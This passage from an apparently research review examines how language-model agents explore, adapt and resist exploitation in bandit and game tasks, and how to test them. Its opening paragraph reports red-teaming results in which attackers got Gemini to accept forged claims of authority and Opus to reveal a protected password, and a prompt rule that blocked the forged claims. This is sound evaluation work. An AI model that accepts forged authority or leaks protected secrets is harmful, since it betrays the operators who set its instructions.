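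Even an adaptive attacker finds only some of a model's weaknesses. The best single attacker found 24 different inputs that worked on Gemini, while all three attackers together found 53, though in three times as many battles. So one attacker's low success rate is weak evidence that a model is hard to exploit, as is a good tournament score.

The models also failed at different tasks. In larger follow-up tests, Gemini accepted a forged claim of authority in 26 of 60 battles, while Opus never did. Opus revealed a protected password in 30 of 60, compared with 3 for Gemini. Only the forged claim is a clear case of misplaced trust, because a model can refuse a request for a password and still reveal it while explaining something else. A change to the prompt supports this distinction. In a new set of battles, telling the defenders to prefer the original task to later additions that contradicted it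 reduced successful forged-claim attacks from 13 in 45 to none, but the password leaked in 18 of 45 battles with or without the instruction.

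## Experiments that try to repair the failures

A repair can also test what caused a failure. For example, giving Qwen a calculator for the UCB scores stopped it from favouring the worse of two peers. But a repair can also bypass a weakness without revealing what it was.

Better prompts, a code interpreter, a randomiser and training on changed tasks each helped in a particular setting. Researchers have also retrained models to make better decisions, left the final choice to a conventional algorithm, and given agents information about opponents and past games.

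### Knowing the rule and choosing something else

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the cause of the failures before trying to repair them. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, on bandit tasks of 50 rounds. When the task had ten arms and the models wrote out their reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average and the two larger ones 65%. The models tried hardly any new arms after the first ten rounds.

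The smallest and largest models failed for different reasons. When one arm filled most of the history, the smallest model chose it again 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest did so only 14% of the time, but it kept choosing the best of the few arms already tried.

The researchers then asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every arm's score and act on the result. Its calculations identified the correct arm 87% of the time. Even when they did, the model chose that arm only 21% of the time. More often it chose the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried (58% according to the results, 64% according to the introduction). Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap.

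The best-scoring arm overall can differ from the best-scoring arm already tried only while some arm is untried. So the model typically worked out that it should try a new arm, then went back to a familiar one. When the harness tried every arm once at the start, the largest model's regret came close to UCB's, which supports this diagnosis. However, Greedy can also match UCB's rewards over 50 rounds, so this doesn't show that the model would return to a good arm after a bad first result.

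Schmied and colleagues also trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning. The model writes its reasoning and picks an arm, and training makes it more likely to write text that led to higher rewards. Nobody tells the model which arm was right. Regret fell in both models. The smallest model tried 12% more of the arms after 30,000 updates, but still explored less than it should have.

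Adding a bonus of one reward point for trying each new arm, only during training, raised the share of arms tried from about 50% to 70% and lowered regret further. Without the bonus, agents may be slow to learn to explore because a first try often brings little immediate reward, while its benefit is spread over many later rounds and mixed with luck.

The same method improved the smallest model's average result against a random tic-tac-toe player from 0.15 to 0.75. The researchers trained the model on tic-tac-toe, so the result shows that the method works on another task, but not that exploration learned on bandits carries over.

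### Copying a bandit algorithm

A model can also copy an algorithm that already explores well. *EVOLvE* (2024) uses UCB, either by adding its guidance to the prompt or by training a model on its behaviour. Small models trained this way could outperform larger models without this training. Schmied and colleagues trained their smallest model on 32,000 UCB runs, after which its regret was similar to UCB's, with or without written reasoning. A small model can therefore explore well on such tasks if it gets the right training.

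Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, compared four ways of training Qwen 2.5 on five-armed bandits:

- **Worked examples.** The model learns to reproduce written UCB calculations and the choices that follow from them.
- **Plain reward.** Reinforcement learning uses the noisy reward of the chosen arm.
- **Regret-based reward.** The best arm always earns 1 and the worst 0, with the others in between according to their true averages. This removes the luck.
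- **UCB match.** A choice earns 1 if UCB would have made it and 0 otherwise.

Training runs lasted 50 rounds and test runs 300. The table gives results for the version with 7 billion weights, from 64 test runs per agent. A suffix failure here means the agent never chose the best arm from round 150 on.

| Agent | Chose the best arm, 300 rounds | Chose the arm with the highest average so far, first 50 rounds | Runs with a suffix failure |
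|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63% | 49% | 0 |
| Worked examples | 81% | 84% | 4 |
| Plain reward | 80% | 78% | 3 |
| Regret-based reward | 81% | 84% | 4 |
| UCB match | 86% | 85% | 6 |
| UCB | 81% | 83% | 3 |
| Greedy | 72% | 90% | 16 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training made the models greedier and more likely to abandon the best arm. The untrained model never abandoned it, but only because it kept spreading its choices across the arms. Its main failure was that it didn't exploit what it knew. Training fixed this, but also made the model sometimes commit to an arm too early.

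It is uncertain whether the plain reward led to more failures. UCB failed just as often, and a split of three failures to none would happen by chance about one time in four. The evidence is stronger for the UCB match, since a split of six to none would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

Models trained to copy UCB fail more often than UCB does, possibly because its runs contain few examples of going back to a neglected arm. In the table, UCB chose the arm with the highest average in 83% of the first 50 rounds, so it chose another arm in about eight. Five of those were the first tries of each arm. Only the remaining three or so rounds per run could teach the model to go back, and a model that ignores them still earns most of the reward.

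The model's written reasoning shows the result. The UCB teacher adds this bonus to an arm's average after t rounds and n tries of that arm:

0.5 × √(log t / n)

In 98% of its explanations, the model trained to match UCB used log(n + 1) in place of log t, where n is the number of times an arm has been tried and t is the current round. For an arm tried twice, UCB's bonus rises from 0.70 at round 50 to 0.84 at round 300, so the arm becomes more attractive the longer it goes unused. With the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.37 until the arm is tried again.

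All four methods still worked in runs six times as long as those in training. They differed more when the type of reward changed. A model trained on worked examples with rewards of 0 and 1 made errors with negative rewards, then often ignored its own calculations. The model trained to match UCB did better. A smaller model, with 3 billion weights, learned from UCB but not from the regret-based reward. The odds stayed fixed in every test, so the results don't show how these greedier models would respond if the odds reversed.

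### Regret and exploitability as training signals

Imitating UCB is a poor way to train an agent that faces adversaries. Park and colleagues proposed training directly on regret, with a loss they call regret-loss. Suppose a model gives action A a probability of 0.5 in the first round and 0.3 in the second. A loses 10 and then 0, while B loses 0 and then 10. The model's expected loss is 5 + 7 = 12, and choosing either action both times would have lost 10, so the regret is 2. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower regret across many sequences of losses.

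The method needs no labels for the correct action, because regret can be calculated from the losses alone. Such labels would be hard to write, since the best action in a round may depend on losses not yet seen. Park and colleagues proved that minimising regret-loss in a model with a single layer of self-attention, the mechanism by which transformers relate parts of a text, can produce follow-the-regularized-leader, the family of algorithms that includes Hedge. The proof does not extend to a full language model with many layers. Park and colleagues also report that regret-loss helped on the kinds of losses on which GPT-4 had failed, which suggests that those failures came from how GPT-4 was trained and not from a limit of self-attention.

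Exploitability can be a training signal in much the same way. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B random payoff tables for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The model had to write a mixed strategy for each player. The researchers added up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, then divided the total by twice the range of the payoffs. A score below 0.10 counted as a success.

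That standard is fairly lenient. In matching pennies, if one player shows heads 70% of the time and the other shows it half the time, the score is 0.4/4 = 0.10, which is exactly the limit.

The researchers trained some models on a solver's answers and others only on the exploitability of their own answers. All the training games had two or three actions per player. In the table, a game counts as solved if at least one of four answers succeeded. The figures for trained models are averages over three training runs.

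| Actions per player | Untrained | Trained on solver's answers | Trained on exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 100% | 85% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 66% |
| 5 | 2% | 61% | 37% |
| 7 | 0% | 32% | 18% |

Training on exploitability worked without using any correct answers, but not reliably. With five actions, the three training runs reached 58%, 40% and 14%. Counting only the first answer lowers the figures to 33% for the models trained on the solver's answers and 21% for the others.

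Both methods did poorly on games with 12 actions. Length alone doesn't explain this, because the models trained on the solver's answers solved 95% of three-action games that had been expanded to 12 actions by adding only actions no sensible player would choose.

This training teaches models to calculate an equilibrium, but the models in Foster's experiment mostly failed to act on it. Nie and colleagues' models only had to write the probabilities down, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could act on them over many rounds. A standard linear program also solved every test game, so there is little practical reason to train a model for this when a harness could call the program.

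### Letting an algorithm make the final choice

*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists prior knowledge and reward predictions among the inputs a language model can supply to a bandit algorithm. Such a hybrid uses the model for the tasks it does well and software for the rest.

LEAD, by Xia and colleagues, was designed for a specific weakness in GPT-4 Turbo. In a dueling bandit, strong regret counts both arms in each duel, so an agent that has found the best arm should make it duel itself. GPT-4 Turbo kept comparing the top few arms instead, even when the prompt told it to settle. It also assumed, wrongly, that an arm can't duel itself. In LEAD, the model suggests arms and an algorithm called Interleaved Filter 2 (IF2) helps to decide which to keep:

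1. The software keeps a list of candidate arms, which at first contains all of them.
2. The model reads the record and suggests two arms. The software runs duels between them until it has a winner.
3. The winner duels the other candidates in turn, and the arms it beats leave the list.
4. If another arm beats it, the software stops following the suggestion and runs one round of IF2, starting from an arm that looks strong in the record.
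5. The process returns to step 2 until only one candidate remains.

Two settings determine how much evidence the software requires before it declares a winner. An arm that wins 60% of its duels needs about 100 duels before its win rate is two standard errors above 50%. A bad suggestion therefore wastes duels but is unlikely to remove the best arm. This lets LEAD inherit IF2's guarantees, and Xia and colleagues report that LEAD also remained robust when they gave the model misleading prompts.

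LEAD's guarantees require preferences that don't change. It corrects the agent's failure to settle by permanently removing arms from the list, so if preferences reversed, the agent would stay with the arm that used to be preferred.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits*, used the model only to predict rewards. In each round, the harness asks the model about every arm separately and gives it the record so far. One version, TS-LLM, picks the arm with the highest prediction and explores by starting at a high temperature that falls over time. The other, RO-LLM, keeps the temperature at zero and lets the software draw an arm at random. The chance of drawing an arm other than the favourite is

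1 / (μ + γ × d)

where d is the difference between that arm's predicted loss and the lowest prediction, and μ and γ are settings. The favourite gets the remaining probability. With five arms, μ = 5 and γ = 50, four arms that each look 0.2 worse than the favourite get 6.7% each, which leaves 73% for the favourite. An arm that looks worse by a full point still gets 1.8%. Bad luck early on can therefore never rule out an arm completely.

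TS-LLM has no such protection. In real Thompson sampling, the estimate for an arm stays uncertain until that arm has been tried often. In TS-LLM the temperature falls for all arms at once, so the agent may stop trying a neglected arm before it has tested it fairly.

Both versions did better than asking the model to choose directly. In tasks built from real texts, direct choice worked about as well as TS-LLM when the meaning of the options helped the model choose, and much worse when it didn't. This suggests that background knowledge had been hiding the model's weak exploration. Most of these tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo and the rest used DeepSeek-V3, so the results cover only models from 2024 or earlier.

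### Adding equilibrium advice and opponent beliefs

Retraining isn't the only way to improve play against opponents. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, changed only what the model sees before each move. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who trained bandit agents.) Their three games were Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards, Liar's Dice, and Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. SAGE adds three things to the prompt:

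- the probability with which a near-equilibrium strategy, calculated in advance, would choose each move
- an estimate of the opponent's style, such as cautious or aggressive
- suggestions, drawn from similar earlier positions, about what the model may have overlooked

The model can depart from the equilibrium advice in response to its opponent's style. In one poker hand, the advice was to check with 99.3% probability. The model bet instead because its opponent seemed to fold too often, and it won the pot.

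The table gives average payoffs per game against six styles of opponent.

| Agent | Leduc Hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy alone | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.08 |
| SAGE | 1.14 | 0.49 | 2.74 |
| SAGE without equilibrium advice | 0.83 | 0.27 | 2.42 |
| SAGE without the style estimate | 1.01 | 0.43 | 1.77 |

Removing the equilibrium advice hurt performance most in poker and Liar's Dice, where the model seems to have lacked a sound default. In Goofspiel, the style estimate mattered more. The quality of the advice also mattered. With a more exploitable reference strategy, SAGE's payoff in Leduc Hold'em was 0.83, barely more than the model got alone.

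These tests favour SAGE because its list of possible styles contained the styles it faced. Against ten other agents in Leduc Hold'em, its average payoff was positive in only five matches. It lost almost three chips per game to a simpler agent that received only equilibrium advice. SAGE had classified that agent as a reckless bettor, and a wrong estimate may have led it into bad departures from equilibrium.

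Chen and colleagues also had opponents change style halfway through 40 games. SAGE then earned the most in Leduc Hold'em and Goofspiel, but the near-equilibrium strategy earned 42 points to SAGE's 34 in Liar's Dice. SAGE's estimate is steady but slow to follow an opponent who changes, because it gives a weight of 85% to the whole record and 15% to the last ten games. If the whole record still points firmly to the old style and the last ten games point to a new one, the new style gets a probability of only 15%.

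### Learning from finished games

In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) gave GPT-5 nano a memory of its own tic-tac-toe games. The opponent played perfectly, so the best possible result was a draw.

A simple memory stores each position with the agent's move and the game's final result, so after a loss even the good moves count as bad. Rada and Lisý's system, REAPER, has the model review each finished game and judge every move separately. After every 20 learning games, REAPER also condenses these reviews into general rules, which can help in positions the agent has never seen.

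After 100 learning games, the agent with the simple memory drew 81.8% of its games. Adding reviews raised this to 82.6%, and adding rules as well raised it to 86.8%, so the rules seem to have contributed most of the gain. REAPER also used fewer tokens per move than the agent with the simple memory, so it didn't improve just by reasoning for longer.

Basic engineering made a far larger difference. An existing memory system, adapted directly, drew no games, mostly because it produced illegal moves or answers that the software couldn't read. Fixing the communication between its parts and removing duplicate memories raised the draw rate to 81.8%.

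Both players see the whole board in tic-tac-toe, so the agent had no need to be unpredictable. The opponent also never adapted to the agent. Harder games may need a different repair. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten of their Connect Four games against a search program, but Rada and Lisý tested the memory only on tic-tac-toe.

### What each repair gives up

| Repair | What it requires | Cost in use | Likely weak point |
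|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-loss | Access to the weights and many loss sequences | No extra calls | Losses unlike those in training |
| Copying UCB | Access to the weights and a suitable teacher | No extra calls | Changing odds |
| Training on exploitability | Access to the weights and known payoffs | Several answers for the best results | Large games |
| LEAD | Fixed preferences and a best arm | Many duels per decision | Reversals |
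| RO-LLM | Useful descriptions of the arms | One call per arm in every round | Poor predictions |
| SAGE | A solved game and a list of styles | About three times the tokens of the model alone in Liar's Dice | Styles missing from the list |
| REAPER | Practice games with clear results | Reviews after games | Lessons that go out of date |

A repair for one setting can make an agent weaker in another. A model that copied UCB perfectly would explore well under fixed odds but would be as predictable as UCB. RO-LLM is harder to predict because its software draws at random. But in the example above, its favourite option still has a 73% chance of being chosen, so an adversary who always punishes that option would do a lot of damage.

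SAGE was tested against opponents that kept a fixed style, opponents that changed style once per match, and ten general-purpose agents. None of them was built to beat SAGE. An opponent trained against it could learn to imitate one style until SAGE's estimate of its style settled, then switch to another.

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew what kind of problem the agent faced and chose the repair to match. SAGE identifies part of the problem itself by estimating the opponent's style, but only within a known game. A deployed agent often has to recognise the problem type first. If it mistakes changing odds for fixed ones, it will trust old results for too long, and it will keep randomising for no benefit if it mistakes a harmless opponent for a hostile one.

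## What each test can and cannot detect

An agent can look reliable in one test and hopeless in another, so a score means little unless we know which faults the test could have exposed. Three invented agents can illustrate this, because their rules are simple enough for us to calculate how they would do in each test.

### Three agents with known habits

Each agent chooses between two options for 100 rounds and picks its first option by coin flip.

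- **The Stayer** repeats its choice after every reward and changes after only 4% of losses, DeepSeek-V3.2's lose-shift rate in the reversal task.
- **The Shifter** also repeats its choice after every reward, but it changes after half of its losses, as people did in that task.
- **The Guesser** flips a coin in every round.

The table gives their expected results, calculated from these rules.

| Test | Measure | Stayer | Shifter | Guesser |
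|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both options pay 25% | Total rewards | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Both options pay 25% | Changes of option | 3 | 37 | 50 |
| Options pay 75% and 25% | Total rewards | 59 | 62 | 50 |
| The same, but the odds swap after round 50 | Total rewards | 55 | 62 | 50 |
| The same swap | Rewards in the next 20 rounds | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| Matching pennies against an informed opponent | Wins minus losses | −91 | −33 | 0 |

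When both options give a reward 25% of the time, an agent's choices don't affect its chance of a reward. Every agent's total has the same average and spread, so comparing totals can't distinguish the agents, however many runs there are. In the planet game with equal odds, the models Wang and colleagues tested that tended to stick with one option averaged between 24.6 and 25.4 rewards at temperature zero. Counting how often an agent switches options reveals this habit, but a test with equal odds can't show whether the habit would reduce rewards if one option were better.

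A test with unequal odds can detect the Guesser, which earns 50 rewards where an agent that always chose the better option would expect 75. It barely distinguishes the other two agents. Both lose three times as often on the worse option as on the better one, so they leave it three times as often and end up spending about three quarters of their time on the better one, though the Stayer takes longer to reach that share.

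The Stayer's habit hurts it more after the odds swap, and it does worse than the Guesser in the 20 rounds that follow. Its total for the whole run still beats the Guesser's by five. Run and Ding warn that an average over the whole run can hide the period in which adaptation matters, and they recommend reporting results before the change, immediately after it and during recovery.

Counting only perseverative errors would make the Guesser look best, because it chooses the old favourite only about once on average before its first change. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) avoids this problem by counting other errors separately. With two options, perseverative errors are the unbroken run of old choices right after the swap, and other errors are later returns to the old favourite. In the 20 rounds after the swap, the Stayer makes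 about 11 perseverative errors and fewer than one other error. The Shifter makes two perseverative errors and four others, and the Guesser makes one perseverative error and nine others.

In matching pennies, the informed opponent knows each agent's rule and always bets that the agent will repeat its last choice. The Shifter repeats its choice after a win, so it loses the next round. After a loss it picks heads or tails with equal probability, so it wins about one round in three overall. The Stayer wins about one in 25. The Guesser breaks even on average against any opponent. If the opponent instead shows heads 75% of the time regardless of what happens, matching pennies becomes the bandit task with odds of 75% and 25%. The Stayer would then finish about 19 wins ahead and the Shifter about 24, while the Guesser would still break even on average.

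The Guesser is the worst of the three under unequal fixed odds and the best against the informed opponent, so no single score ranks their reliability. Averaging the test results wouldn't solve this, because the right weights depend on where the agent will be used.

### How many runs a result needs

Expected values leave out luck, which can easily hide differences of this size. In the five-button room, where the odds are 0.6 and 0.4, the spread of an agent's total over 100 rounds follows in three steps:

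1. A single reward has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, whichever button the agent presses. Over 100 presses of the same button the variance is 24, so the standard deviation is √24, or about 4.9 rewards.
2. The average of 10 such runs has a standard error of 4.9/√10, or about 1.5.
3. Suppose the agent locks on to the best button in half of its runs and a wrong one in the other half. Its expected total is then either 60 or 40, which adds 10² = 100 to the variance. The standard deviation rises to √124, or about 11.1, and the standard error with 10 runs to 3.5.

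Suppose that two agents' average totals differ by three rewards, about as much as UCB's and Greedy's median totals did, and that one has a standard deviation of 4.9 and the other 11.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs

n ≈ 2.8² × (24 + 124) / 3² ≈ 130

runs of each agent. With 10 runs, the totals can easily put the agents in the wrong order. In the experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the one prompt that made GPT-4 explore well collected about three fewer rewards in its median run than the basic prompt, which led to suffix failures (abandoning the best option for good) half the time.

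A tester who knows the odds can remove the luck in the payouts by scoring each choice by the button's true average instead of the reward it gave. An agent locked on to the best button then scores exactly 60 in every run. The difference between lucky and unlucky runs remains, and it is the hardest part to measure when lock-in is rare.

If an agent gets stuck on a wrong option in a share q of its runs, the chance of seeing no such failure in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 5% and 10 runs, that chance is 60%. A tester would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or 299 runs if q were 1%. Ten runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 26%.

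Comparing two rare failure rates takes even more runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found failure rates of one in 40 and five in 40 when they compared a summary with a raw history. If those were the true rates, reliably telling them apart would take just over 100 runs of each prompt. At 100 rounds per run, that is more than 10,000 model calls per prompt.

Repeating one prompt also provides little evidence of how the agent would respond to another. Foster collected thousands of replies to his game with unequal prizes, but based the uncertainty of his main estimates on the 12 versions of each prompt because replies to the same version tend to be similar.

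Small samples can make exploitability look higher or lower than it is. If a tester picks the best reply to ten of the Guesser's choices in matching pennies and scores it on the same ten choices, a Guesser that chooses at random will appear to lose about 0.25 per round on average, because ten coin flips seldom split evenly. Foster avoided this error by splitting his data. A small sample can also miss a real weakness. Foster's fitted opponent gained nothing from Claude Haiku 5.5 when Haiku had a randomiser, but the data are still consistent with a gain of up to 14% for an opponent that knew Haiku's exact probabilities.

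### What else could explain a score

**Option names and order.** If the agents always start with the first option listed in the prompt, the order of the options can decide which agent looks better. With reward probabilities of 75% and 25%, the Stayer earns about 66 rewards on average and the Shifter about 63 when the better option is always listed first. When it is always listed second, the Stayer earns about 53 and the Shifter about 62.

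An action's label also affects how often a model chooses it. When Nemotron 3.5 Lightning answered Foster's prompts immediately, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. The amount of money can also affect choices. In one role, Gemma 4 chose Left in 21% of its immediate answers with a base prize of $10, 40% with $100 and 25% with $1,000, although the equilibrium was the same. Testers should use every name and position equally often and report the results for each separately, because opposite biases can cancel out in the average.

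A test that forbids reasoning may exaggerate models' failures to explore, because reasoning often helped them explore in the bandit tasks. In Foster's game, forbidding reasoning instead understated Nemotron's failure. When the largest prize was at its highest value, Nemotron chose Top in 55% of immediate answers, close to the equilibrium of 50%, but in 97% of answers after reasoning. The immediate answers were close to equilibrium partly because the model's biases toward particular labels cancelled out.

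Limiting the length of a model's reasoning can also bias a test. A 16,384-token limit cut off 285 of Qwen3.8's first 3,024 game replies, nearly all of them in the versions with larger prizes. Discarding those replies would have removed the longest deliberations from the conditions Foster most wanted to study. After he doubled the limit, it cut off only seven of 8,648 replies.

**Familiar games.** Foster took his game from a 2001 study by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. In two of the 20 replies he read, Gemini 3.8 Flash named that study. It chose Top in one and Bottom in the other, so recognising the game didn't lead to a standard answer. But a model that remembers a published result may not be solving the game it was given. A better test would change the story and the payoffs so that the published answer is no longer correct.

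**Sampling settings.** An agent may be predictable at one temperature but not at another. When answering immediately at a temperature of 0.25, Qwen3.8 chose the same action at least 95% of the time in 122 of 216 prompt versions. At 1.25, it did so in only two. Raising the temperature further made about 15% of its replies invalid. Counting invalid replies as losses, as Wang and colleagues did, can make formatting errors look like bad decisions, so testers should report invalid replies separately.

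**Changed model versions.** A company can replace a model and keep selling access under the same name. Zhang and colleagues, who compared directed exploration in people and models, recorded that "deepseek-chat" gave them DeepSeek-V3-0324 in April 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in March 2026. An adversary trained on the earlier version could therefore be tested on a different model under the same name. If it failed, the tester couldn't tell whether the new model was harder to steer or the adversary had learned to steer only the old one. Success would be easier to interpret, since an adversary trained on the new version could probably do at least as well.

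**Human data from another task**

The Shifter would match people in the noisy reversal task, but it would look only half as flexible as the people in *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior*, whose feedback was certain. A human benchmark needs to come from people given the same odds, instructions and feedback as the model.

Formulas fitted to an agent's choices need a similar check, because *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* found that a rule without learning can still predict choices well. With equal odds of 25%, "repeat the last choice" would correctly predict 97% of the Stayer's choices. Testers should therefore run the fitted formula on the task, using its own choices, and check whether it reproduces the agent's behaviour, including its response to a reversal.

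### A practical test sequence

A good sequence of tests changes one thing at a time, so that a new failure has few possible causes. The model version, sampling settings and amount of reasoning should stay the same throughout, while the names and order of the options rotate.

| Condition to add | Measure to report | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Two options with equal odds | Changes of option, and choices by name and position | Whether the agent sticks to an option or favours a label |
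| Five options paying 0.6 and 0.4 | True average reward of the chosen options, and suffix failures in at least 100 runs | Whether the agent finds a good option and keeps it under these odds |
| A summary of the same history | Change in both measures | Whether trouble reading the raw record contributes to the failure |
| Two options whose odds swap, with an unchanged control | Rewards, perseverative errors and other errors in the next 20 rounds | How quickly the agent adapts |
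| A history that starts at the swap | Improvement over the full history | Whether old results hold the agent back |
| A return to the original odds | Recovery time compared with the first swap | Whether earlier experience speeds up the second recovery |
| An opponent with a fixed bias | Wins minus losses | Whether the agent can take advantage of a habit |
| An opponent trained on this model version | The opponent's gain over equilibrium in new games | A minimum estimate of exploitability |
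| The same opponent, with a randomiser for the agent | Change in the opponent's gain, and how often the agent uses the tool | Whether access to random numbers reduces the weakness |

In one test, based on Run and Ding's proposals for testing agents in changing environments, the agent sees only the results since the swap. The software removes the outdated results, so the agent doesn't have to notice the change. If the agent then does well, its main problem with the full history was noticing the change or ignoring old evidence. If it still does badly, it probably can't use even valid evidence well.

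Run and Ding also recommend the reverse test, which adds old results to a prompt that already contains enough new ones. The comparison prompt should contain neutral filler in place of the old results, with the same length and format, because a longer prompt could harm performance by itself. The old results should also look convincing, since an agent can easily ignore a weak record. Suppose an agent chooses the better option 80% of the time with the filler and 60% with the old results. The 20-percentage-point difference measures how much the old results mislead it.

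Fast recovery from a swap doesn't prove that the agent understood what happened. The Shifter recovers within a few rounds, but it reacts only to its latest result. Zeng and Wang's task is a stricter test because all the correct answers flip together, so an agent that relearns each item separately will get each one wrong once.

A small gain for the trained opponent means little without the test against a fixed bias, because the Guesser would also keep that gain small but would fail the fixed-bias test.

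Testers should run simple agents such as the Stayer, the Shifter and the Guesser through the same software before paying for thousands of model calls. These agents' expected scores are easy to calculate, so a mismatch reveals errors in the harness or the scoring. If the planned number of runs can't distinguish the three on a measure designed to do so, it probably won't distinguish two language models either.
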